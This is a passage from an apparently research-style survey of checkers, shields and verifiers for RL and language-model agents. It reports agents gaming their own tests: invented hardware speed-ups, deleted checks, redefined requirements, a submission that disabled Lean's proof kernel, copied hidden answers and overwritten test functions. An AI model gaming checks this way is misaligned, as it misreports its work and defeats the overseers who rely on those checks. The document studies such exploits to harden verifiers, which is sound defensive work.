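Fulton and Platzer (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods*, try to deal with wrong models directly. They use a theorem prover to verify a control model that combines discrete decisions with continuous motion. Such a model might allow a train to brake at any time but to accelerate only if it could still stop in time. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025), which builds on their method, rewrites the verified model in a simple, mechanical way to produce the check on the agent's actions.

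Fulton and Platzer also check whether the environment behaves as the model predicts. As long as it does, the agent may take only verified actions. When it doesn't, the agent stops pursuing efficiency and tries to learn a way back to states that the model covers. In the tank, a jump from 3 to 6 would start this recovery, whereas a shield with a paradise state would switch off.

The recovery has no guarantee of its own. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2022) note in *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI* that the agent may choose unsafe actions once the model has proved wrong, although a measure of the agent's distance from the modelled states can guide it back to them. The warning may also come too late. If the tank's first unexpected inflow happens at level 8, the overflow is the first sign that the model is wrong.

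The follow-up, *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (2019), prepares several verified models in advance and selects among them during the run based on the data. Suppose the tank's designers know that opening the valve raises the level by a fixed amount per step, but not whether that amount is 2, 3 or 4. A cautious shield would at first let the valve open only when the level is 6 or lower, which is safe under all three models. After observing a rise of 3, it could discard the other two models and let the valve open at level 7 as well. If the true amount is 5, none of the models is right, and the first opening at level 6 causes an overflow.

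### Shields against simulator exploits

During training, the simulator is the agent's environment, including its bugs, so the shield's guarantee can fail when the simulator departs from the shield's abstraction. Suppose the designers of the box robot write a rule that the box must never overlap the partition, and give the shield an abstraction in which the partition is solid, as it would be in reality. In this abstraction, a push against the partition leaves the box where it is. No push can break the rule, so the shield permits every push. If a bug in the simulator then lets the box sink into the partition, the rule is broken and the game still counts as won.

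To block the push, the designers must either include in the abstraction the possibility of a box passing through a solid partition, or forbid the robot to push towards the partition on contact. Either way, someone must already suspect the flaw or be cautious enough to distrust all contact between solid bodies. Distrusting all contact would block many legitimate actions, since the robot has to touch the box to carry it.

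A shield that reads its state from the simulator can also inherit the simulator's errors. When the robot shoves the box through the partition within one time step, the simulator reports the box in front of the partition and then behind it, so a shield that tests only those two positions for overlap does not detect the collision. Alshiekh and colleagues' *Seaquest* shield took the submarine's depth, oxygen and number of divers directly from the simulator's state. That is reasonable for a game, where nothing outside the simulator matters, but an error in the simulator's oxygen count would have given the shield a wrong value too.

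*Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (2020) criticises earlier shielding methods for relying on hand-made descriptions of the state. It proposes training a detector to find the relevant objects in images, and allowing for the detector's errors in the constraints. This makes shields practical for robots with cameras. It gives less protection against simulator bugs, because the images come from the same simulator and also show the box jumping through the partition.

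A model of real physics can still be useful if designers treat any disagreement with it as an alarm. Fulton and Platzer's check on the environment would detect that the box has reached a place that a solid partition should have blocked. In their work, such a mismatch suggests that the model is wrong, but here the simulator is wrong, so the mismatch is evidence of an exploit.

Many exploits involve no physical danger. Osei's cleaning robot covered dirt with a rug without hitting anything, so a shield against collisions, falls and excessive force would have permitted every step. Shields can also enforce rules about the task. One of the *Seaquest* rules forbids the submarine from surfacing without any divers while it has plenty of oxygen. A rule against covering dirt would work the same way, but the designers would have to think of it first.

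### Whether agents come to depend on a shield

An agent that never crashes during training may not learn to avoid crashes. Könighofer and colleagues tested this with a Snake agent whose rewards encouraged it to cut off its opponent, which is a risky way to win. They trained one agent without a shield and three with shields. One of the three shields only blocked actions. The other two also gave the agent a penalty of 100 for each action they blocked, and differed in how much risk they tolerated. Afterwards, each agent played 1,000 games without a shield and 1,000 with a strict one:

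| Training | Wins without a shield | Wins with a shield |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 |
| Strict shield, no penalties | 698 | 906 |
| Strict shield with penalties | 776 | 919 |
| Lenient shield with penalties | 741 | 925 |

The four agents did about equally well with a shield, but without one, the agent that had trained unshielded won at least 94 more games than any of the others. Tests at regular intervals during training showed the same pattern, as did a more cautious agent on another map, although on that map the strict shield with penalties reduced collisions considerably. These results come from one game, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere.

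This is probably because an agent whose shield only blocks actions never collides, so it never learns from the penalty for colliding. Penalizing blocked actions restores some of this information, but Könighofer and colleagues suggest that these penalties are harder to learn from, because each one follows a move that could lead to a collision several steps later rather than the collision itself.

Dalal and colleagues saw a more encouraging result in recordings of one spaceship task, where the safety layer intervened less often as training went on. This suggests that the agent was gradually learning to steer away from the walls by itself. But they don't report how the trained agent performed without the layer, so the recordings don't show that the agent no longer needed it.

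A robot's dependence on its shield matters when designers use the shield only in the simulator. Suppose the box robot's shield replaces each push against the partition with a harmless movement, and the training program credits the push with whatever reward that movement earns. The robot may then keep choosing to push. Without the shield, the physical robot may drive the box into a real partition and damage both.

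## What makes a checker independent of the agent

The box robot can only move its joints, so it can't rewrite the program that measures overlap. A language-model agent often works on the same computer as its checker, where it can read files, change them and run commands. Some agents even write the tests that decide whether they have succeeded. A checker is fully independent of such an agent only if it meets four conditions:

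- The agent cannot edit the checker or its verdict.
- The agent cannot supply the checker's constants or formulas. A robot that could set the overlap limit to one metre would pass every time.
- The agent cannot read anything that would let it fit the test without doing the task, such as stored answers or the exact cases it will face.
- The agent and the checker do not share a mistaken assumption. If both rest on the same misreading of a requirement, the checker will accept the wrong result.

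File permissions and separate machines can stop an agent from editing its checker, but they do nothing about a shared misunderstanding.

### Agents that wrote their own tests

In a September 2026 preprint, *Grounding SWE-Agent Decisions in Architecture-0 Design*, Wang and Liu studied agents that controlled both the tests and the numbers in them. The agents had to plan a software system before any code existed and decide whether a design could meet limits on memory, response time and cost. One model played both an architect, who proposed designs, and an auditor, who criticised them. Each debate was meant to end with a verdict that the requirements were either met or impossible to meet.

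When the two roles only exchanged text, a cooperative auditor tended to dismiss serious conflicts as points for later improvement. Instructions to be adversarial ended this leniency, but on harder cases the agents produced calculations that were internally consistent but physically impossible.

The researchers next let the agents test their designs with short Python scripts. The agents received a list of fixed limits, and a script that found a violation stopped with an error. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Qwen-Max all sometimes made a script pass without improving the design. Wang and Liu sort this gaming into three layers:

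| Layer | What the agent changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | facts about the hardware | GPT-4o assumed an unexplained speed-up that halved the time for encryption |
| Validation | the test itself | Qwen-Max left out a check on processor use |
| Semantic | the meaning of the requirements | Claude 3.5 Sonnet reduced the data that the system had to keep |

In GPT-4o's case, two copies of a database could disagree for at most 500 milliseconds, and the script had calculated 550. After the invented speed-up it calculated 495, and the auditor accepted the result without asking where the speed-up came from. (Encryption had taken 50 milliseconds, so halving it explains only 25 of the 55 saved. Something else in the script must have changed too.)

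Claude 3.5 Sonnet had to fit a system that received 100,000 orders a second into 16 gigabytes of memory. The architect calculated that the system needed more than 71 gigabytes and correctly conceded that the task was impossible. The auditor disagreed and proposed cutting each order to 23 bytes and keeping only three minutes of orders in memory. That comes to 100,000 × 180 × 23 bytes, or about 0.4 gigabytes. The new calculation was sound, but it was for a different system from the one in the requirements.

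### A guard that does its own arithmetic

Wang and Liu's remedy, the Physical Mapping Guard, takes the calculation away from the agent. The agent submits a structured description that lists the design's components, the load on them and the connections between them. It may not include formulas. A separate program then works through the description:

1. It rejects descriptions that it cannot interpret, such as those with unknown component types or connections to missing components.
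2. It follows requests along the connections to find the load on each component.
3. It converts each load into memory, delay, cost and so on, using a stored profile for that type of component.
4. It combines the results, for example by adding up memory and finding the slowest path through the system.
5. It compares each total with its limit.

The comparison uses the formula

s · (p − l) / l

where p is the predicted amount, l is the limit, and s is 1 for a maximum and −1 for a minimum. Any value above 0 is a violation. A delay of 550 milliseconds against a maximum of 500 gives 0.1, or 10 per cent too much.

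The agent sees the limits stated in its task and its own totals for them, but not the limits that come from technical documentation. If a design breaks one of these hidden limits, the agent gets only a general warning. In one trial, Qwen-Max wrote a delay of 50 milliseconds into its description. The guard instead used the 250 milliseconds in its stored profile and reported a violation.

Wang and Liu ran three models five times each on three cases, for 45 core trials. They found no gaming in the physical or validation layer and seven instances in the semantic layer. The final judgement was correct in 27 trials, or 60 per cent. They also adapted four public design exercises, on which GPT-4o gamed its own scripts in 3 of 12 runs, while three models working with the guard gamed it in none of 36.

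Most of the semantic gaming came from the case with 100,000 orders a second, in which the database had to confirm every order immediately. Claude 4.5 Sonnet let a fast temporary store confirm the orders and passed them to the database later, at 8,000 transactions a second. The guard accepted this because a database can handle that rate, but the rate came from the agent's own description, so the agent still supplied a number that decided the result. The backlog would also have grown throughout the peak unless each transaction stored more than a dozen orders.

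Stating the requirement more firmly made little difference. When the instructions said that an order counted only once the database had stored it, Claude 4.5 Sonnet still reinterpreted the requirement in three of five runs, as often as before.

### How much the trials show

The guard's design rules out the first two layers of gaming. The agent writes no test script, so it has no check to delete, and it can't invent faster hardware because it can't change the stored profiles. The zeros therefore show only that no agent found a hole in the guard's program, and the agents may still have been trying. Wang and Liu call Qwen-Max's 50 milliseconds a fabricated parameter but report a count of zero for the physical layer, so that count evidently leaves out failed attempts.

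The samples are also small. If agents found a hole in 6 per cent of trials, a set of 45 would contain no such case about one time in sixteen. On the public exercises, only GPT-4o was tested both with and without the guard, and it gamed 3 of 12 runs without the guard and none of 12 with it. If the guard had no effect, three gaming runs out of 24 would all fall in the unguarded group about one time in nine. In the core cases, the comparison with the earlier scripts also involves a change of model, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 4.5 Sonnet.

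The figures for correct judgements are of little use for assessing the guard's value. Two of the three core cases were solvable, so an agent that always answered "solvable" would have been right in 67 per cent of trials, more often than the tested agents were. All four public exercises were solvable, and the agents judged them correctly in 32 of 36 runs.

Many errors arose because the auditor could overrule the guard's verdict. Auditors made serious mistakes in ten core trials, nine of which ended in a wrong judgement. In one, the guard had passed a design for 500 requests a second, but the auditor tested it at 50,000 and declared the task impossible. When the researchers barred GPT-4o's auditor from adding its own loads or requirements, all 12 of its runs on the public exercises were correct.

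### When a submission carries the exploit

The guard is easier to protect than most verifiers because it receives only a description, while a verifier for programming tasks usually has to build or run what the agent wrote. *BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) describes two runs from Terminal-Bench 3, a set of command-line tasks for agents. In both runs, a verifier in an isolated environment gave full reward to a hack.

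The first task was to prove a theorem in Lean, a programming language in which a small trusted program, the kernel, checks each proof. The agent's submission included a setting that turned off this check. The verifier rebuilt the project with that setting and accepted an invalid proof. The agent had not modified the verifier, but its submission controlled how the verifier worked.

In the other task, the agent had to work out which telecom records belonged to the same customer. It found the hidden answers in a public copy of the task online and converted them into the required format. The submission passed all ten tests, and no check of the finished file could have shown how the agent produced it. Another agent solved the task honestly and received the same reward.

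Zeng, Liu and Lin (2026), in *Multi-step SWE*, treat everything an agent submits as potentially hostile. Their benchmark has 69 programming tasks, each a chain of 5 to 15 steps, and grades every step in a separate container, an isolated environment with its own files. When they attacked early versions of their own verifiers, they found that submitted code ran inside this container during grading, so it could still change the recorded reward, replace the program that ran the tests or read the expected outputs. They then repaired the verifiers to run submitted code without the permissions it would need to do this.

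Another attack needed no special permissions. The task was to speed up an encryption function, and the verifier timed it repeatedly on the same inputs. A submission that reused its earlier outputs appeared to be 194 times faster, against 38 times for the reference solution. Isolation can't prevent this, because the flaw is in what the test measures. The verifier now changes the inputs each time.

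### Which protections help

Zheng and colleagues examined 419 exploits of 178 task packages (the files and settings that make up a task) and estimated how many each common protection would have made impossible. They classified the weaknesses by how an agent could influence its reward, for instance by seeing protected information or controlling files that the verifier relies on.

| Protection used alone | Estimated effect |
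|---|---|
| Run the verifier in a separate environment | removes 82 to 95 per cent of exposures of four kinds: leaked information, control of trusted files, undeclared inputs and untrusted scores |
| Hide the verifier's files until grading | achieves most of the same effect on leaked information |
| Make task files read-only | removes a third of the exposures through control of trusted files |
| Run the agent without administrator rights | removes about half of the exposures through leaked information and trusted files |
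| Restrict the agent's use of the operating system | removes 2 per cent of exposures |
| Block network access | removes 2 per cent of exposures |

None of the six helped with verifiers that treat a crash or missing result as a pass, or with tests that don't capture what the task means. These faults concern how the verifier interprets a result, so they remain even if the agent can't reach the verifier.

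The estimates come from old records, and an agent that found one route closed might have looked for another. They also depend on which tasks the records cover. Blocking the network would have stopped the agent that downloaded the customer labels, but most exploits in the collection didn't need network access.

The BenchShield tool takes evidence from the machine running the test rather than from the agent's account of its work. It records what the agent could read or change, what reached the verifier and where the score came from. In a test with 60 deliberate exploits, it attributed 50 to the agent, left 8 undecided and classified 2 as only weaknesses in the task. It certified none as clean, but it wrongly attributed exploits to the agent in 3 of 84 honest runs.

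Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, tested protections on live agents. Thirteen models worked on data processing, log analysis and similar tasks that had honest solutions but also offered shortcuts. In one run, OpenAI's o3 found a file of precomputed answers beside the log it was supposed to search, and copied them. When that file was out of reach, it solved the task honestly. Thaman applied four protections, separately and together:

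| Condition | Share of runs with an exploit |
|---|---|
| No added protection | 6.5% |
| Random names or codes in intermediate files | 5.2% |
| Verification of each step | 4.4% |
| Less access to files | 4.1% |
| Grader outside the agent's environment, with strict rules for its input | 3.8% |
| All four | 0.8% |

The share of tasks solved fell only from 83.2 to 82.8 per cent, so the protections did not noticeably obstruct honest work. If each protection had independently removed its own share of exploits, about 1.3 per cent of runs would still have contained an exploit. The observed rate was 0.8 per cent, which suggests the protections work at least as well together as they do separately.

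Part of this fall is also by design, since an agent can't copy answers from a file that isn't there. The 0.8 per cent also depends on a program that recognises known kinds of exploit in the logs. Thaman checked 50 runs that the program had not flagged and found no missed exploits, but a sample that small can't rule out a miss rate of several per cent. Thaman therefore treats the reported rates as lower bounds. The thirteen models all date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may find exploits that these did not.

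### What the agent may read

An agent that learns how a scorer works can exploit it without changing it. In August 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported on OpenAI agents that had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during a test. METR said the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand the test's scorer, rather than to steal the answers.

Keeping the checker secret makes this harder, but it also withholds useful information from honest agents. In eight of Wang and Liu's trials, the guard correctly reported a violation but the architect failed to repair the design. Wang and Liu attribute this partly to the hidden limits, because an agent that learns only that a database is overloaded doesn't know how much load to remove. This is plausible, but they didn't compare hidden limits with visible ones. In the Qwen-Max trial, the guard reported the delay of 250 milliseconds,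 but the model still failed to find a better design. It suggested adding hardware, negotiating the limit or asking outside experts.

Hidden tests can also reject good work if the instructions leave out something the tests require. Zeng and colleagues cite a review of SWE-bench, a widely used set of programming tasks, in which annotators flagged 61.1 per cent of sampled tasks for tests that might reject valid solutions. To reduce such false rejections, Zeng and colleagues base the instructions and the verifier on the same published material, such as the specification of a programming language. Many of their tasks also include sample checks that the agent can run, but the final grading mostly uses different cases.

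*PyRUA-DataFarm* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, November 2026) uses a checker that the agent can consult but not read. The system produces training data for robots. A coding agent builds a simulation of a task from one recording of a real robot and writes a controller that performs the task. Before the agent writes the controller, another agent role creates the checker from a list of task stages, success conditions and forbidden shortcuts, such as teleporting objects or relaxing the definition of success. The checker then stays fixed.

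The agent can test its controller from a set of practice starting positions and learn whether each attempt passed. It can't read the judge or run the reserved starting positions that the judge uses to decide whether to admit the controller. Because the judge already exists, nobody can adjust it to suit a controller that almost works.

Reserved starting positions protect against a controller that works only in the situations where its author practised, but not against a gap in the judge's rules. If a judge for the box task checked only whether the box was on the shelf, a robot could tip the shelf over and still pass from every starting position. Something similar seems to have happened in one of Zhang and colleagues' runs, where the system accepted movements that exceeded the real robot's joint speed limit.

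The researchers trained robot policies on the resulting data and tested them on real hardware, where they succeeded in 93 of 100 trials, compared with 84 for policies trained on the same number of human demonstrations. This is indirect evidence that the admitted movements seldom relied on flaws in the simulator, since a real robot can't use those flaws. The result doesn't show how much the frozen judge contributed, because the researchers did not compare it with a judge that the controller's author could read or change.

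### Shared mistakes

Zhang and colleagues' judge and controller follow the same task description, so an error in it can affect both. Writing them separately doesn't remove this risk, and different authors may make the same mistakes even when the description is correct.

Knight and Leveson (1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*. At the time, some engineers proposed making critical software more reliable by having several teams write the same program and using the majority output. They hoped that different teams would make different mistakes. If two programs each fail on one input in a thousand, and their failures are independent, both will fail on only one input in a million.

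Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program from one specification, without working together. The program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each version first had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared their answers with those of a reference program.

Six of the versions never failed, and each of the others was right on more than 99 per cent of the inputs. But at least two versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, and on some inputs as many as eight did. These joint failures were far more common than they would have been if the versions had failed independently, and Knight and Leveson rejected the assumption of independence with 99 per cent confidence.

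Some of the shared failures came from the same reasonable-looking idea. The programs had to compare angles, and several programmers compared their cosines instead. This gives the same answer in exact mathematics, but sometimes didn't with the program's limited numerical precision. Without copying one another, the programmers had reasoned about the same difficult point in the same way.

Suppose an agent gets 10 per cent of its tasks wrong, and its checker would misjudge 10 per cent of tasks. If their errors are unrelated, the checker accepts a wrong result on about 1 per cent of all tasks. If they fail on the same tasks, the checker accepts every one of the agent's errors, which is 10 per cent of all tasks. The checker's average accuracy is 90 per cent in both cases, so measuring it doesn't show whether the checker's errors are independent of the agent's.

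The experiment used student programmers and a single specification, so its numbers don't carry over to language models, but it does show that separate authorship is weak evidence of independent errors. The evidence is weaker still when one model plays both roles, as in Wang and Liu's debates, or when a monitor uses the same model as the agent it inspects. A second program may still be useful, since most failures of one version in the experiment could be detected by comparing it with the others.

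A second checker is more likely to help if it uses a different method than if it only has a different author. In the box example, another program that measures overlap at the logged positions would miss the fast shove for the same reason the original did. A program that checks whether the box passed through the doorway would catch it, because that test doesn't depend on detecting a collision.

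## What a checker can guarantee against exploits nobody foresaw

Suppose the program that measures overlap has no bugs, the robot can't tamper with it, and the simulator gives it a complete log. Then no run the program accepts contains an overlap deeper than two millimetres at any logged step, however long the search lasts and whatever trick the optimiser finds.

This guarantee does not cover every exploit. For that, every run in both P (what the simulator permits) and A (what the checker accepts) would also have to be in I (what the designers intend). The designers can prove things about A by analysing the checker's code, but that analysis cannot show that A matches an intention nobody has written down.

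### Unforeseen methods and unforeseen effects

A checker can still catch an exploit that nobody imagined if the exploit has an effect that somebody did imagine. The vibrating soft robots, for example, drew energy from the simulator's collision correction, so a rule based on conservation of energy could have rejected them:

E(t+1) − E(t) ≤ W(t) + ε

Here E is the robot's total energy at a step, including energy stored in its body and its contacts, W is the work its muscles or motors do during the step, and ε is a small allowance for rounding. The rule isn't specific to collisions or vibration, so it covers any bug that adds energy, even in a part of the simulator the designers never examined. An optimiser could still gain up to ε at every step, so the checker should also test the running total.

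In the search for solar-panel structures, a similar rule would limit the power the panels absorb to the sunlight that enters the permitted space. A stack of panels that intercepts the same light several times could break this rule, whichever bug made it possible. But a design that actually collects 60 per cent of the available light could have some of it counted twice and be credited with 100 per cent without breaking the rule. The checker could catch this double counting by applying the rule to each ray separately.

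An energy conservation check doesn't catch the robot pressing the box slowly through the partition. The spring-like contact stores energy on the way in and returns it on the way out, so the energy balance is correct throughout. The designers need a different rule, that solid bodies don't pass through each other.

General rules can also describe a task. Osei designed the cleaning robot's cost signal to penalise the exploits already discovered, which were covering dirt and holding on to it. A checker could instead compare the amount of dirt that has disappeared from view with the amount in the bin. In Osei's small world the two approaches agree, because those exploits are the only ways dirt can disappear without going into the bin. In a larger world, only the comparison with the bin would catch a robot that pushed dirt behind a cupboard.

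A rule of this kind doesn't help when nobody foresaw the effect, such as the robot tipping the shelf over. The designers might have written a broader rule requiring everything except the robot and the box to end where it started. This would catch the tipped shelf and also a toppled lamp. It would miss a shelf that the robot cracks without moving, because the log records only positions. Broader rules cover more unforeseen effects, but only those that change a quantity somebody chose to record.

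### A correct proof of an empty claim

Formal proof makes a checker more reliable but doesn't improve the rules it checks. In *SpecRL*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained language models to write specifications for existing programs in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. A Dafny specification states conditions on a program's inputs and outputs, and the checker proves that the program always meets them. If the only condition on the output is "true", the proof succeeds for every program.

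Other weak specifications are harder to spot. Suppose a program should return the largest number in a list, and the only condition checked is that the result is at least as large as every number in the list. This condition sounds right, but it allows results that aren't in the list. An optimiser could submit a program that adds up the numbers. The sum of non-negative numbers is never smaller than any one of them, so the proof would be valid, but for the list 3, 1, 4, 1, 5 the program would return 14 instead of 5.

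A reward for successful proofs favours weak specifications, because they are easier to prove. Huang and colleagues therefore gave a reward of 0.50 for specifications that Dafny could read, compile and prove, and up to 0.50 more for rejecting wrong outputs. They created the wrong outputs by running each program on sample inputs and altering the results. The wrong outputs were 14, 100 and 3 for the list above, and 99 for an empty list. The weak specification, which applied only to non-empty lists, rejected one of the four. With the added condition that the result must come from the list, it rejected three.

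The researchers also gave a reward of zero to empty specifications such as "true". Otherwise "true" would have earned 0.50, more than the 0.20 for a serious attempt that compiled but failed the proof.

On programs the models had not trained on, the largest model's specifications rejected 24 per cent of the wrong outputs, up from 18 per cent before reinforcement learning, but still failed to reject about three-quarters of them. In a separate test, a smaller model received no reward for a successful proof. It did better on the remaining tests, with the share of wrong outputs rejected rising from 22 to 29 per cent, but it got worse at the task, because Dafny could prove fewer of its specifications than before reinforcement learning.

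Weak specifications came from the original data as well as from training. One reference specification, for a program that searches a list for a name, required only that any reported match exist. A program that always answered "not found" would have satisfied it.

Huang and colleagues acknowledge that a specification can reject every test in a finite set and still miss something. They also measure completeness against the program, not against what its author wanted, so a perfectly complete specification of a program with a bug describes the bug.

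### Why a ban leads to the next exploit

When designers discover a gap in their rules, they usually forbid the behaviour that exploited it. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* argues that this often fails in a predictable way. If the designers add a penalty that excludes the best-scoring option, X, the next-best option may be the one most similar to X that the penalty doesn't cover. As the designers ban each method in turn, the box robot can move from the slow press to the fast shove, and then to tipping the shelf.

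The argument needs three preconditions, which *Nearest unblocked strategy* sets out:

- The optimiser selects options by their results, so another route to the same result is also attractive.
- The domain is too rich for the designers to list every option close to the one they banned.
- The optimiser has no complete description of what the designers value.

Noughts and crosses fails the second precondition. A player that must avoid the centre square can't find another square that works almost like it, because anyone can list all nine. Chess is much richer, but winning is exactly defined, so a chess program's designers don't need to keep patching its definition of a won position.

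A comment under *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* reports that Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko found nearby strategies in a naval wargame after the rules changed. The anecdote is second-hand, but it matches what happened with the floating solar panels and the slivers that followed them. The argument is weaker for bugs in a fixed simulator, which has a finite amount of code. Correcting the contact physics could remove a whole family of exploits at once, whereas a vague objective can keep producing new ones.

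Arbital's remedy is to list permitted behaviour instead of forbidden behaviour. The checker then rejects anything its designers failed to think of, which a list of forbidden behaviour would let through, so their oversights mostly lead to false rejects. For the box, the designers might accept only runs in which the robot grips the box, carries it through the doorway and sets it on an upright shelf.

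Permitted lists can exclude much legitimate behaviour. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, measured this on every possible program model of a few very small sizes. A model was safe if it never performed a forbidden operation, and the simplest permitted list admitted only models that didn't contain the operation at all. It admitted no unsafe models, but it also admitted only 71.9 per cent of the safe models with three states and 47.3 per cent of those with five. A less crude list would do better, since models this small can be classified exactly.

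A permitted list can also let exploits through if its entries are too broad. For example, the entry "carries the box through the doorway" covers a robot that exploits a friction bug to glide there. An agent may also satisfy the wording of an entry by changing what its terms mean, as in the database cases where the agent redefined when an order counted as stored.

### Repairs against stronger attackers

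*Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong et al., 2026) tested how well repairs to a verifier protect against attackers that weren't involved in making them. The researchers first moved each verifier to a separate environment that received only specified output files. A relatively weak language model, GPT-5.6-Luna, then worked as both attacker and repairer. The attacker could read the verifier's code and tried to earn full reward without doing the task. The repairer patched whatever the attacker exploited, and the attacker tried again, for up to 15 rounds.

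Each patch had to pass a review for weakened or altered requirements. Known honest solutions also had to keep passing, and a new agent had to solve the task without help. The researchers then told stronger models to attack the repaired verifiers. For Claude Opus 5 on 102 command-line tasks, the shares of successful attempts were:

| Stage | Honest attempts | Attacks without hints | Attacks with hints from published exploits | Attacks by an agent that can read the verifier |
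|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original verifier | 93.1% | 69.9% | 95.4% | 99.3% |
| Separate environment only | 94.4% | 30.1% | 18.3% | 96.1% |
| After 15 rounds of repair | 91.2% | 12.1% | 5.2% | 63.1% |

The attackers had instructions to cheat, so these figures measure what was possible, not how often the model would cheat by itself.

The repairs therefore gave some protection against attacks that the repairer had never seen. It is unclear how much of this protection extends to new kinds of exploit, because Opus 5 may often have tried the same tricks as the weaker attacker. When Opus 5 could read the verifier, it still succeeded in most attempts. The gains also slowed, with its success rate falling by 19 percentage points in the first two rounds and by only 14 in the next thirteen.

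One task, to fix a fault in the astronomy software Astropy, followed the nearest-unblocked pattern closely. The attacker first replaced the tests, so the repairer supplied its own. The attacker then disabled the library function that compared results. The repairer wrote a new comparison function, which the attacker overwrote. Later attacks faked answers to the test cases, skipped tests and ended the program early. But in the final evaluation, all three attempts by Opus 5 to cheat on this task failed, while all three succeeded against a version that the repairer had patched only once.

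Failed attacks are not enough to show that a checker is secure. In a set of tasks on speeding up graphics-processor programs, Opus 5's attacks never succeeded without hints after the repairs, but they succeeded in 81.1 per cent of attempts when it could read the verifier. The exploits still existed, but attackers without access to the code hadn't found them.

Zeng and colleagues also ran the repairs without checking each patch. Attacks by an agent that could read the verifier succeeded 57.5 per cent of the time, compared with 63.1 per cent under the full method. But honest attempts succeeded only 71.2 per cent of the time, because some patches blocked exploits in ways that also blocked legitimate work.

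### The effect of a larger search

Suppose one candidate in 1,000 is an exploit, and every exploit outscores every honest candidate. The best of 1,000 candidates is then an exploit whenever the search has produced at least one, which happens with probability 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63 per cent. More generally, if p is the share of candidates that are exploits, m is the share of exploits that the checker misses, and N is the number of candidates, the probability that the search returns an exploit is

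1 − (1 − p · m)ᴺ

Without a checker, m is 1. For a checker that catches 99 per cent of exploits, m is 0.01.

| Candidates | Without a checker | With a 99 per cent checker |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 63% | 1% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 10% |
| 100,000 | almost 100% | 63% |

The checker is equally accurate in every row, but a search a hundred times larger cancels its benefit. The checker would have to catch 99.99 per cent of exploits to keep the risk near 1 per cent with 100,000 candidates.

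This calculation assumes that candidates are independent and that the checker misses each exploit with the same probability, independently of the others. It also assumes that the checker accepts at least some honest candidates. If the search learns, candidates are no longer independent, usually for the worse, because the search produces more candidates like any exploit that got through.

The second assumption can be too pessimistic. Suppose the simulator has only one exploit, and there is a 1 per cent chance that the designers wrote a checker that misses it. A larger search then can't raise the risk above 1 per cent, because in the other 99 per cent of cases the checker catches the exploit every time. Real checkers probably fall in between, catching or missing large groups of related exploits together.

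### Choosing at random among the better candidates

The risk grows with the search because the search always returns its highest-scoring candidate. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a different kind of agent, the quantilizer, in a paper that MIRI announced in *New paper* (2015). Her motivating example is an agent that tries to make money on the stock market without regard for whether it causes a crash.

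A quantilizer starts from a base distribution, a source of candidates that the designers consider reasonably safe, such as past human behaviour. It ranks the candidates by score and picks one at random from the top fraction q. With q = 0.1, it picks from the best tenth. No candidate can then become more than ten times as likely as it was under the base distribution. For any cost c that is never negative,

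average c under the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) · average c under the base distribution

The designers don't have to know what c measures. It could be damage to the shelf, an exploit in the simulator or something nobody has thought of. They only need to be confident that the base distribution seldom produces it.

In the previous example, one candidate in 1,000 was an exploit and exploits had the highest scores. All the exploits then lie in the top tenth, where they make up 1 per cent of the candidates, so the quantilizer returns an exploit with a probability of 1 per cent. This stays the same whether it ranks 1,000 candidates or 100,000. If the scores of honest candidates follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, different values of q give:

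| q | Average score when the choice is honest | Probability of an exploit | Probability with a 99 per cent checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.2% | 0.002% |
| 0.1 | 1.8 | 1% | 0.01% |
| 0.01 | 2.7 | 10% | 0.1% |
| 0.001 | 3.4 | 100% | 1% |

The last score applies only with the checker, since without it the top thousandth contains nothing but exploits. The best honest candidate out of 1,000 would score about 3.2, so a quantilizer with q = 0.1 gives up almost half of that. A checker lets the designers use a smaller q at the same risk, because it removes most exploits from the base distribution.

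*Embedded Agency* (2019) asks where a trusted base distribution would come from and how anyone would choose the acceptable risk. It warns that increasing optimisation seems to improve performance until the method fails, possibly suddenly. The table shows such a failure. Without a checker, reducing q from 0.01 to 0.001 raises the probability of an exploit from 10 to 100 per cent, with no sign of the problem in the score.

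For some tasks, a safe base distribution is too weak to be useful. A robot that moves at random might put the box on the shelf once in 10,000 attempts, so nearly all of the top tenth of its attempts would be failures. Quantilizing each action separately is also a problem, because an agent that does this for ten successive actions at q = 0.1 could make one particular sequence ten billion times as likely as it was under the base distribution. The designers would therefore have to apply the method to whole plans.

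*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) doesn't expect the benefits of quantilizers to justify their drawbacks, because they restrict an agent's planning everywhere, including where there is nothing to exploit. In a discussion on Forethought's newsletter, someone who co-wrote a post about risk-averse AI called training a quantilizer an open problem.

### What a training record cannot reveal

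Designers might hope to find the missed exploits by studying the training record. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove that in one common arrangement the record can't be enough. They study language models that learn from a verifier's verdicts, and they make three assumptions:

- The verifier stays the same throughout training.
- It accepts every correct answer, so its only errors are false accepts.
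- Nothing in the record carries information about correctness beyond the verifier's verdicts.

The record can contain everything else, including every question, answer and verdict, the model's parameters, and the size and direction of every update.

The proof compares different possibilities for which answers are correct. Suppose the verifier accepts two answers to a question, A and B. In the first case, A is correct and B is an exploit, and in the second it's the reverse. The verifier gives both answers a reward of 1 in both cases, so training proceeds the same way and produces the same record. A monitor that flags B is right in the first case but wrong in the second. Similarly, an update that makes B rarer suppresses an exploit in the first case but a correct answer in the second.

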